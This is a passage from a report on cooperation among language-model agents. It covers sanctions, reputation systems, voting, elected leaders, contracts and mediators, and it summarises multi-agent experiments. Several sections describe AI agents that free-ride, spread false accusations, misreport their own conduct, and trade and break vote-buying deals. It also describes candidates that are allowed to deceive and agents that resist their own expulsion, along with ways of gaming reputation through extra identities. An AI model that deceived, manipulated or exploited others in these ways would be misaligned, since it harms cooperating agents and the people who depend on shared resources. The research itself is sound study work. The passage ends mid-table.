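Later evidence weakens the link between reasoning and defection. As described earlier, the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reasoned. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this may be because developers now train even non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models. The instructions probably matter too. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, while Li and Shirado set no goal. With that instruction, GPT-4o contributed about 20% of the time in a public goods game, even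 though a contributor again got back half of what it put in. GPT-4o was also made to reason before it answered, so the instruction may explain only part of the difference between the two studies.

Reasoning can also help a group survive. In the self-governed fishery described earlier, Rehm tested a setting in which the lake could eventually support only four of the five agents. When agents lacked extended reasoning, 1 of 40 runs lasted all twelve rounds with no agent starving, compared with 11 when they had it. But all 11 groups survived by removing members, so reasoning helped them limit demand rather than share the remaining fish among all five.

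These results suggest that reasoning makes agents better at finding whatever their instructions and the rules reward, which is free-riding in a one-off public goods game but may be restraint or expulsion in a shrinking fishery. A reliable fine should deter an agent that free-rides because it has worked out that doing so benefits it, provided the agent can't avoid the fine by leaving.

### Leaving the group, or turning its sanctions on cooperators

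In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, an agent can escape sanctions by choosing the group without them. Agents running o1-mini did so 72% of the time, but avoiding punishment came up in only 7% of their explanations for choosing a group, about as often as in those of the cooperative models. Avoiding risk or complexity came up more often.

Leaving does little harm to the others in this game because each group has its own pot. Suppose six agents contribute everything in the sanctioning group, while the seventh leaves and keeps its tokens. The six earn 52 tokens each and the seventh earns 40, so it has a reason to come back. If the seventh agent could avoid the sanctions but still share the pot, it would earn 67 tokens and the six contributors would earn 47 each.

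Most of the commons discussed so far are like the second case. An agent that refuses to accept fines can still fish in the lake, and an assistant that ignores a code of conduct can still send requests to the server. Voluntary sanctions therefore work best when combined with a limit on outsiders, such as denying them access to the resource.

A hostile agent may prefer to stay and use the sanctions itself. Suppose one of the seven contributes nothing and spends all 20 sanctioning tokens punishing the six contributors equally. Each contributor loses 10 tokens and ends the round with 37, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The attacker still earns 47 before anyone retaliates. If the contributors blame each other, they may start a cycle of revenge. Fines may not stop the attacker if it is seeking conflict rather than tokens.

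Many of the successful commons that Ostrom studied started with small penalties, which limits the harm from honest mistakes but not from an agent that means to do damage. A group can protect its cooperators better by restricting the power to punish. For example, the software that runs the game could reject any punishment of an agent that had contributed at least 15 tokens. The attacker would then be unable to punish the six contributors, but they could still punish it for keeping its tokens.

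## Does reputation keep agents honest, and how is it gamed?

An agent can punish a free-rider by refusing to deal with it, which can save the resources the agent would have spent on imposing a fine. But agents need to know how a possible partner has behaved, and the sanction fails if the partner can hide or replace a bad record.

### Helping those who help others

Two agents that meet often can return each other's help directly. In a large population most partners are strangers, so agents have to rely on indirect reciprocity, where an agent helps one stranger in the hope that another will later help it. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with a donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Each agent has an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the agent helps and falls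 by one when it refuses. Agents called discriminators help only recipients with a high enough score.

Whether this sustains cooperation depends on *q*, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. Suppose that agents are donors and recipients equally often, and that they help everyone except known defectors. Over one turn in each role, a cooperator earns *b* − *c*. A lone defector pays nothing and gets help only from donors that don't know its record, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Cooperating is better when

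*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, cooperators do better than defectors only when donors know a partner's record more than a third of the time. A cooperator earns 2 points. A defector, who is refused help whenever donors know its record, earns 1.5 points if they know it half the time and 2.25 if they know it only a quarter of the time.

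The same reasoning shows how many permanent defectors such a group can bear. If they make up a share *f* of the population, cooperators still earn more than defectors when

*q* > *c* / ((1 − *f*)*b* + *fc*).

With the same costs and benefits, the required chance that a donor knows a recipient's record rises from 33% to 40% when a quarter of the population always defects, and to 50% when half does. If donors know every record, cooperators stay ahead however many defectors there are. Donors can refuse to help defectors, but contributors in the public goods game could not keep free-riders from sharing the pot, so with a multiplier of 2, cooperation broke down once half the group defected.

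Refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation gives it a reason to cooperate if it wants help in future. If it doesn't care, refusal still protects the other agents, because they stop giving it anything. Both effects require the others to have something to withhold, so a bad reputation alone does not stop an agent from fishing at the lake.

### When a refusal counts against the refuser

This calculation assumes that an agent keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help a defector, which is not true under image scoring. If agent A refuses to help B, a known defector, A's score falls. Agent C, which sees only that score, may then refuse to help A, and C's score falls too. A would have done better to help B, but if every agent helps defectors, defectors prosper.

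In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, with 100 agents and no mutation, every agent had become a discriminator by generation 166. When offspring occasionally received a random new strategy, cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminators displaced defectors, agents that helped everyone gradually replaced the discriminators, and the defectors then returned. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theoretical work found that image scoring does not stabilise cooperation when agents sometimes fail to help by mistake.

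A better rule also considers whom the donor refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight such rules, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same opinion of each agent. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what the eight have in common. Good agents help each other, and one that refuses to help a good recipient gets a bad reputation. A good agent can refuse to help a bad one and keep its good reputation, and a bad agent can recover by helping a good one. The table compares image scoring with two of the eight.

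| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Score rises | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Score falls | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Score rises | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Score falls | Good | Good |

Under stern judging, an agent that helps known defectors also gets a bad reputation. This removes the advantage of second-order free-riders, which in this game are agents that help everyone and leave it to others to refuse defectors.

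Glynatsi and colleagues also calculate what a good name is worth. Under both simple standing and stern judging, the answer is exactly *b*. An agent's next act as a donor replaces its record, and on average it will be a recipient once before then. If the group misjudges an act with probability *μ*, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good name by 1 − 2*μ*, so it pays when

(1 − 2*μ*)*b* > *c*.

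With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, cooperation survives as long as the group misjudges fewer than a third of acts.

However, this works only if agents make the same mistakes about one another. Suppose A saw B defect and refuses to help it, but C missed the defection and still thinks B is good. Under stern judging, C considers A bad. If C then refuses to help A, agents that still consider A good will consider C bad, and the disagreement spreads. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that in 2018 Christian Hilbe and colleagues found conditions under which the leading eight stop being stable once agents observe different things.

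Gossip can bring agents' opinions of one another back into agreement. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents that averaged their opinions of others with those of agents within a set distance. Varying that distance from zero to the whole population affected how much the agents cooperated, both in a prisoner's dilemma with changing groups and in Harvest, the apple-picking commons described earlier. In Harvest, spreading reputations also increased rewards and made agents more peaceful. But Wu and Silva made each agent's reputation part of its reward, which gave agents an incentive to keep a good reputation even where nobody could withhold apples from them. A competitor's agent might not have that incentive.

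### Do language models use reputations?

An early test found large differences between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave twelve agents 10 units each and had them play a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No pair met twice. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continued for ten generations, and every agent in a run used the same model.

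Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative on average. GPT-4o became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may require a certain level of initial generosity, though five runs give little evidence of where that threshold lies.

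When donors saw only the most recent step, Claude made less progress and Gemini made none, so information about a partner's partners seemed to help. It did not help newer models in the side-by-side test by Tewolde and colleagues, where reputation did poorly overall. Reputation raised welfare from 7% of the cooperative optimum to 32% when agents saw only a partner's own record, and to 23% when they also saw information about the partner's partners.

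Vallinder and Hughes then let donors give up some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups ended up richer than before, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that chance could also explain part of the gain. Gemini's groups punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer, while the results for GPT-4o's groups changed little.

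In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a mixed population of twenty GPT-4o mini agents, ten given selfish descriptions and ten given altruistic ones. Their system, RepuNet, had each agent write a short assessment of every partner and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. Agents could also pass on gossip, and they chose whether to keep or cut ties with each partner.

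The agents faced three dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save electricity, and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table gives the cooperation rate over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving electricity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
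| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The selfish agents must have changed their behaviour too. If all twenty played the prisoner's dilemma equally often, a rate of 93% means the selfish ones cooperated at least 86% of the time, even if the altruists always did. Without the system, the altruists must also have mostly defected. Ren and colleagues also saw cooperation in the same game rise from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

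Gossip added only two to four percentage points, so first-hand experience mattered more. About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scheme was positive, so it may be less useful for warning about defectors. RepuNet's prompts asked agents to rate themselves and others on trustworthiness and willingness to help. These repeated reminders may have encouraged cooperation apart from any fear of losing partners. The agents also kept fixed names, and the selfish ones were not told to lie about others.

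Gossip matters more when agents never meet the same partner again. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had self-interested agents play such a donation game with no fixed end. Only the recipient saw what the donor did, but it could tell everyone in a public message, using one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Without these messages, six of the eight models never cooperated, and the other two cooperated 8% and 36% of the time. With the messages, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning.

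Reasoning models responded most consistently to incentives. They mostly defected when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, and cooperated more when future rewards counted for more. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had first agreed which number meant "good". Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages, which, unlike a single digit, can explain why a donor refused.

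### False reports and extra identities

A less-aligned agent can try to change what others believe instead of changing its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the attackers. The more capable models compared reports with their own experience and stopped helping agents that had repeatedly defected.

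These attackers were fairly easy to expose because they defected against everyone. A pair that treated most partners well and lied only about a few competitors would leave much less first-hand evidence. In a separate test, donors could describe their own conduct to the group. The strongest reasoning models stayed mostly cooperative and honest. Weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually reduced their earnings.

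False reports become more dangerous when one owner can create many agents. Suppose a group averages everyone's opinion of an agent, as Wu and Silva's agents do when gossip reaches the whole population. Ten honest agents rate a defector at −1. If its owner registers thirty more agents that each rate it at +1, its average rises to +0.5. RepuNet's agents gave more credence to gossip from agents with good reputations, but the thirty new agents can build good reputations by praising each other.

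### Starting again under a new name

An agent can also discard a bad reputation by opening a new account. If the others treat newcomers as good, a defector can do this after every offence and earn 3 a turn in the earlier example, while cooperators earn 2. Giving agents access to every account's record doesn't prevent this, because a new account has no record.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study a convention that removes this advantage. Newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have earned a good name. Suppose a newcomer has to help others for one turn without receiving help. It loses 1 in that turn, while an established member earns 2. An established agent that defects saves 1 but then gives up 3 to establish a new name, so it no longer gains by defecting.

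Dues also reduce what honest newcomers earn. An agent that stays for ten turns earns 17 instead of 20, a loss of 15%, but one that stays for only two turns earns 1 instead of 4, a loss of 75%. Dues would therefore take an especially large share of earnings from AI agents that people create for a single short task. Friedman and Resnick prove that this loss is hard to avoid. In a large population of randomly matched players who have finite lives, occasionally make mistakes and can change their names, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one with dues.

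The alternative is to make names harder to replace. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online accounts usually cause problems because they are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person events where each person can get exactly one online persona without revealing who they are. This would also prevent one person from casting thirty votes.

A person can run thousands of AI agents, so a reputation system needs more than a name for each agent. In 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed infrastructure for linking an agent's actions to a person or company, along with IDs for individual agents and certificates describing their properties. If the link is reliable, a bad record can follow an owner from one agent to the next, a new agent can start with its owner's good reputation instead of having to earn trust first, and a group can count an owner's thirty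 agents as one participant.

However, an owner's record is less informative about any particular agent, because the owner can replace the underlying model or change its instructions overnight while keeping the name. If many agents share a name, one faulty agent can ruin the reputation of all the others. That gives the owner a strong reason to fix the fault, but it also makes false accusations more damaging.

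### Saving a good name for a large theft

Even with a permanent identity, an agent can behave well until it has a chance to steal something valuable. In the earlier example, a good name is worth 3, so an agent has reason to protect it only if it would gain less than that by cheating. It might handle a hundred small purchases honestly and then keep a payment of 50. Scores that average past conduct make this strategy easier. If a score averages an agent's last ten acts, counting each as +1 or −1, one theft after nine honest acts lowers it only from 1 to 0.8, however large the theft.

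One remedy for gaming is to weight each act by the amount at stake, and another is to make a bad reputation last longer. Glynatsi and colleagues show that a good reputation is worth more when a bad one is harder to shed, but the group's mistakes then also harm honest agents more. Neither remedy deters an agent from cheating on its last task, when it no longer needs a good reputation.

A group can cap each deal at the value of a good reputation to the agent, or require a deposit for any amount above that. With a cap of 3 units, an agent can't take 50 in one deal, even if it is faulty or no longer values its reputation. The cap has to apply to all of an owner's agents combined, because otherwise seventeen of them could take 50 units between them.

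## Can agents vote their way to rules that hold?

Agents can vote on limits such as a cap on each deal. If the result binds everyone, including the agents that voted against it, a vote can restrain a selfish minority, but it can't protect the group from a misaligned majority. Language-model agents also tend to reject laws that would expel a member they can identify, even when the group's survival depends on expelling that member.

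### Why a binding vote restrains a minority

Suppose each of the five agents at the lake proposes a catch, and a gate then holds all of them to the median, the middle proposal in order of size. If four propose 10 fish and one proposes 30, the limit is 10, and the greedy agent can't raise it by proposing 300. The limit rises only if at least three of the five agents propose more than 10. If the limit were the average, the single proposal of 30 would raise it to 14.

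*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this rule on people recruited online. In the game, groups of five play in sequence, like generations. The first group receives a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or fewer, the pool refills for the next group. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing. After each group there is an 80% chance of another. Each person plays in only one group, so nobody profits from their own restraint.

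Without a vote, 68% of people took 10 units or fewer, yet only four of the 20 pools survived the first group, and none lasted to the fourth. The other 32% were enough to cause this, because only about 15% of random groups of five would include none of them. Restrained members would be the majority in 81% of groups, so a vote should help even if nobody becomes less greedy. When the median vote set everyone's share, all 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

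The result depended on the vote binding everyone. In another version, the vote bound only three members of each group, and the other two chose how much to take. The pool was intact in 6% of cases without a vote, 32% with the partial vote and 100% with the full one, counting groups that inherited an empty pool as failures. If the two unbound members take 20 units each, the other three have to cut their shares to 3 units each to save the pool.

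Hauser and colleagues also simulated longer games by drawing new groups at random from the same decisions. After fifteen generations, 84% of pools survived under the full vote and 1.5% under the partial vote. Some pools failed even under the full vote because 12% of voters proposed more than 10 units. A group of five includes three or more such voters about 1.4% of the time, so the chance of this happening at least once in fifteen generations is nearly one in five.

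*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with a stricter limit of 40 units per group. Groups without a vote left enough for the pool to refill 17% of the time, compared with 88% for groups with one. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23% and 85%. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that peer punishment was only partially successful in a version of the same game.

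A vote can work by overruling greedy members or by making others less greedy. To separate these effects, Balmford and colleagues applied the median rule to the choices of people who had not voted. When the limit was known, this raised the simulated refill rate from 19% to 33%, compared with 90% for people who had actually voted. Most of the improvement therefore came from people restraining themselves, probably because they knew that nobody in their group could exploit them. When the limit was uncertain, the rule accounted for more of the improvement, raising the rate from 8% to 56%, compared with 78% for actual voters. Agents with fixed policies would get only the benefit of the rule itself.

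The vote could work in these experiments only if players cared about strangers, because a purely selfish player would propose taking 20 units. Selfishness matters less when the voters bear the consequences. In the public goods game with five agents and a multiplier of 2, each agent earns 2 units if the vote commits everyone to contributing and 1 if it commits everyone to keeping their unit. Even a selfish group would vote to contribute, because the result binds every member and no one can free-ride.

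But an assistant that exists for a single short task is more like a member of one generation. It loses nothing if the shared service fails after its task is done, so it has a reason to vote for a high limit. One remedy would be to give the vote to the assistant's owner, who will probably need the service again.

### When misaligned agents hold the majority

Five agents can all vote on every rule, but a service with thousands of users might leave its rules to a small random committee. Suppose that a share *p* of a large population is misaligned, and that misaligned members vote together. They control a committee of five if they hold at least three seats, which happens with probability

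10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Misaligned share of the population | Committee of 5 | Committee of 15 | Any number of copies that share the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Less than 0.01% | 10% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 60% |

The figures for committees of 5 and 15 assume that members' faults are independent. If all five members run the same model and share its faults, either all of them are misaligned or none are. The chance of a misaligned majority then rises from 0.9% to 10% when the misaligned share is 10%, and from 16% to 30% when the share is 30%. Adding more copies doesn't reduce it. Even if only one committee in five consists of copies, the average risk at a misaligned share of 10% is 2.7%, three times as high as with independent members.

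Small risks also accumulate. If the service draws a new committee of independent members every month, the chance that misaligned members control at least one committee within a year is about 10% when *p* is 10%, and 88% when *p* is 30%. At the lake, a single bad decision could remove all the fish. A ceiling on the total catch that no committee can raise would limit the damage.

An owner can also increase *p* by registering more accounts. If the owner of one of the five agents at the lake adds six more, that owner has seven of the eleven votes and can set the median alone. Votes, like reputations, therefore have to belong to owners rather than accounts.

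### Electing a leader

A group can also elect a leader to propose a plan. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding elections to GovSim, the fishery simulation described earlier. Most groups had four candidates and four voters. Each candidate's prompt included a social value orientation, ranging from altruistic to competitive, and an instruction to keep it secret.

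A run lasted up to six rounds. In each round, the candidates wrote agendas and the voters elected a leader by plurality, so the candidate with the most votes won even without a majority. All eight agents then chose their catches privately, and any of them could ignore the leader's agenda. Only the leader saw what each agent had caught, and it reported to the group before a discussion. The prompts told agents to be honest in half of the runs and allowed them to lie or leave things out in public statements in the other half.

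Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders collected 55.4% more than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. Averaging their published results across models, group sizes and honesty prompts gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%. Each cell in the following table gives the total catch for a group of eight, followed by the number of rounds it survived.

| Model and prompt | No leader | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader |
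|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, honest | 118; 1.9 rounds | 179; 4.5 rounds | 221; 5.8 rounds |
| GPT-4o, deception allowed | 118; 1.9 rounds | 168; 4.1 rounds | 197; 5.2 rounds |
| GPT-4.1, honest | 153; 3.5 rounds | 178; 5.4 rounds | 173; 6.0 rounds |
| GPT-4.1, deception allowed | 127; 3.4 rounds | 133; 3.3 rounds | 166; 5.0 rounds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, honest | 114; 5.9 rounds | 213; 5.7 rounds | 224; 6.0 rounds |
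| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deception allowed | 129; 5.2 rounds | 206; 5.8 rounds | 211; 6.0 rounds |

Leaders helped the models in different ways. Without a leader, GPT-4o groups usually destroyed the resource early, so leaders mainly helped them survive. Gemini groups without leaders lasted nearly all six rounds but caught far less than they could have. With elected leaders, they caught much more without depleting the resource.

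Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive candidates often received no votes. This is encouraging, because the voters had to judge the candidates by their agendas and past conduct. But the comparison with leaderless groups may overstate the effect of elections. The leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, whereas many of the groups with leaders included altruistic or prosocial candidates, whose small catches would have helped the fishery even if nobody had followed a leader.

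Competitive candidates and deception together could cancel the gain from electing a leader. GPT-4o groups in which three of the four candidates were self-interested and the prompts allowed deception caught 122 units and lasted 1.8 rounds, about the same as without a leader. The competitive candidate took an average of 24 units a round, nearly four times an equal share of what the fishery could usually sustain, and it could keep fishing even if voters kept it out of office. With honest prompts, groups with the same mix of candidates caught 171 units and lasted 3.9 rounds.

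The harm also depended on the model. Gemini's groups did well, catching 195 units and lasting 5.5 rounds, even when most candidates were self-interested and deception was allowed. GPT-4.1's groups of twenty lasted only 1.5 rounds when deception was allowed, even though three of their four candidates were prosocial or altruistic.

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader survived longer than the average group with elections in all eight combinations of model, group size and prompt, and caught more in seven. These groups also had no competitive or individualistic candidates, which probably accounts for some of the difference. With a fixed competitive leader, the resource lasted only one round in most runs. Elections are therefore most useful when an organiser can't tell in advance which agents would lead well.

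Elections offer lasting protection only if voters will replace a bad leader. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public goods game with five agents. A manager saw each member's contribution and could punish or reward individuals, and the group held an election every five rounds. Groups made up of a single model re-elected their first manager in all 27 later elections. Mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48 elections, in which Grok and Claude agents replaced each other.

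Challengers often split the opposing vote. With five voters, a manager that votes for itself and wins one other vote stays in office if the remaining three each back a different candidate. Most groups continued to contribute, so low turnover doesn't prove the managers were bad, but it suggests that elections may be slow to remove a manager that becomes harmful. A yes-or-no vote on keeping the manager would at least prevent its opponents from splitting their votes.

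Paying the manager also changed the campaigns. Only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered favours for votes when the job was unpaid, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents did so too when it paid 5 tokens a round. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end.

The manager's power to punish may have mattered less than it first appears. Grok agents contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager or communication, and in every case with a manager and full communication. But communication alone raised their rate to 95% in another test. For Qwen agents, the rate was 62% with communication alone and between 56% and 76% with both. Each setting had only five runs, and any contribution, however small, counted as cooperation.

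### Voting on laws that enforce themselves

Unlike an agenda, which agents must choose to follow, a law can bind them if software applies it. In some experiments, agents vote on norms written in ordinary language or sit in the legislatures of simulated towns. In Rehm's self-governed fishery, described earlier, agents vote on laws written as short programs after previewing what each would do that day. An approved law runs in every later round and can cap catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or remove a member.

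The five agents each need 7 fish a round, 35 in total. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings and starves once they run out. Rehm compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could only talk, in three versions of the fishery. The table shows how often a group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. A group that deliberately removed a member could still count as a success.

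| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round by the end | Could only talk | Could also pass laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Scarce | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help in the abundant fishery, with nine more successes in 40 runs (p = 0.035). After correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made, the p-value rose to 0.211, so chance remains a plausible explanation. There was no clear gain in either of the harsher fisheries.

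Agents were much more willing to limit catches than to remove anyone. Across the three fisheries, they proposed 2,171 laws and passed about a quarter of them. Nearly half of the proposals included catch caps, and 35% of those passed. Laws that named a member to remove made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed.

Many of the removal laws would also have removed more agents than necessary. A healthy lake in the scarce fishery could feed exactly four agents, so removing one would have been enough. But of the 118 laws there that named members for removal, 91 named at least two, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents voted for these laws 6% of the time when they would have been removed and 18% of the time when they would have been spared.

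When one agent could pass laws alone, every removal law took effect, but only 15% of groups survived without anyone starving, and this improvement could be due to chance. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised the success rate to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the treasury, but they could solve the shortage without choosing someone to remove.

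### Voting to expel a harmful member

Expulsion limits what a member can do, so it can work even on an agent that ignores fines. But the group has to approve the expulsion first. In Rehm's replayed vote, described earlier, approval was 8% when the preview named a member for immediate removal and 55% when the removal would happen later.

Further tests help separate the effects of timing and naming. Immediate removal of one unnamed agent won 15% approval, so hiding the name made little difference. Deferred removal won 33% when voters learned which agent would be removed. Naming another agent reduced approval of deferred removal by only 5.5 percentage points, while naming the voter itself reduced it by 39. Much of the resistance to deferred removal was therefore self-protection.

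A group that wants the power to expel harmful members should therefore probably adopt an expulsion rule before it suspects anyone. For example, the group might agree that any agent that exceeds its catch limit twice will lose access to the lake. Software can then apply the rule without another vote. For the rule to work, expelled agents must also be unable to return under new names.

A hostile agent could use the same method to remove a cooperative member by proposing an expulsion law that affects nobody today but will soon apply to its target. To guard against this, the preview could show whom the law would remove in several likely future situations, though that would also make some useful laws harder to pass.

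Winning a separate vote on each accused member may be much harder. Suppose four agents vote on whether to expel the fifth, and expulsion needs three votes. If each votes yes 18% of the time, independently of the others, the vote succeeds only about 2% of the time. Strong evidence might raise each agent's chance of voting yes to 80%, and the vote would then succeed 82% of the time. But if one of the four is a copy of the accused agent's model and always votes no, the other three must all vote yes, and the chance falls to 51%.

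Rehm's removal laws addressed scarcity, not wrongdoing, so agents might be more willing to expel a member that had broken a rule. One test suggests that they care about the grounds for removal. When Rehm told some voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed in that case, their approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Approval fell by only 10 points when voters were told that the removed agent would not survive.

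Those requirements can protect innocent members, but they take time. In the earlier example, one agent taking 30 fish a month emptied the lake in the second month, so a rule that warns an agent for its first offence and expels it for its second would come too late. Even if the group expelled the agent after its first large catch, only 60 fish would remain, and the other four would have to limit their combined catch to 10 in the second month for the lake to refill. The group can avoid that loss only if a cap is in force before the first offence.

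## Do contracts and mediators work better than reputation or repetition?

Contracts and mediators let agents commit to how they will act before anyone can do damage. In the most direct comparison so far, both produced more cooperation among language models than repeated play or reputation did. But both work only if agents agree to take part, and the comparison included no agents that were trying to cause harm.

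### How each device changes the prisoner's dilemma

A contract here is an agreement, made before the game, on payments that depend on what each agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example contract that fits this game, under which a defector pays its partner 1.5 points and the payments cancel if both defect.

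A lone defector and its partner then each end up with 1.5 points. If the partner cooperates, an agent gets 2 points for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore half a point better whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperating the better choice, because without the payment, defecting never gains an agent more than 1 point. Both agents have a reason to sign, since without the contract they would both defect and get 1 point each.

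The payment also protects the cooperator. Suppose the partner signs and then defects anyway, because it is faulty or because points don't affect its choices. The cooperator still gets 1.5 points, which is more than it would get from mutual defection. So a contract can be worth signing even with an agent it won't deter, provided someone can collect the payment.

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what an agent earns.

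| Agent's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator is at least as good for an agent as the alternatives, whatever its partner does, and it is the best choice if the partner also delegates. If the partner always defects, an agent that delegates gets 1 point rather than the 0 it would get by cooperating, but it receives no compensation.

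Contracts and mediators both work mainly through incentives, but a mediator also prevents two agents that have delegated to it from defecting on each other.

### Larger groups and missing signatures

Contracts extend easily to the public goods game. With five agents and a multiplier of 2, an agent gains 0.6 points by keeping its unit. If every defector has to pay 0.7 points to the others, contributing is the better choice however many others defect. In the repeated game, by contrast, the threat to stop contributing no longer worked once half the group always defected.

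The difficulty with contracts is getting everyone to sign. If a contract needs every signature, one agent that refuses can deny the benefit to all the others. If each agent signs with a probability of 95%, a group of five will have such a contract 77% of the time, but a group of 64 only 4%.

A contract can instead bind only those who sign. In a group of ten with a multiplier of 2, six signatories that all contribute earn 1.2 points each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed. The four outsiders earn 2.2, so every agent would rather be an outsider. One remedy is to have the contract take effect only if at least six agents sign. If exactly six have signed, none of them gains by withdrawing, because the contract would lapse and the agent that withdrew would earn only 1.

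### Six models in four dilemmas

CoopEval (Tewolde et al.) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, using the same games and models for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every combination, including with copies of themselves, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. In the third, the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each agent gets that many points. Otherwise, the agent with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, each gets 5 points, but an agent that names 4 against a 5 gets 6, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name 2.

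The fourth was a trust game. An investor chooses whether to entrust more money to a partner, who chooses at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if the investor doesn't invest and the partner doesn't share. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the outcomes of the last three rounds. Under the other two mechanisms, each agent designed and proposed a mediator or a contract. All the agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most approvals won. If it was a mediator, each agent decided whether to delegate to it. If it was a contract, each agent decided whether to sign, and it took effect only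 if everyone did.

The table shows normalised welfare, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the other columns rescale their results for each game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
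| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
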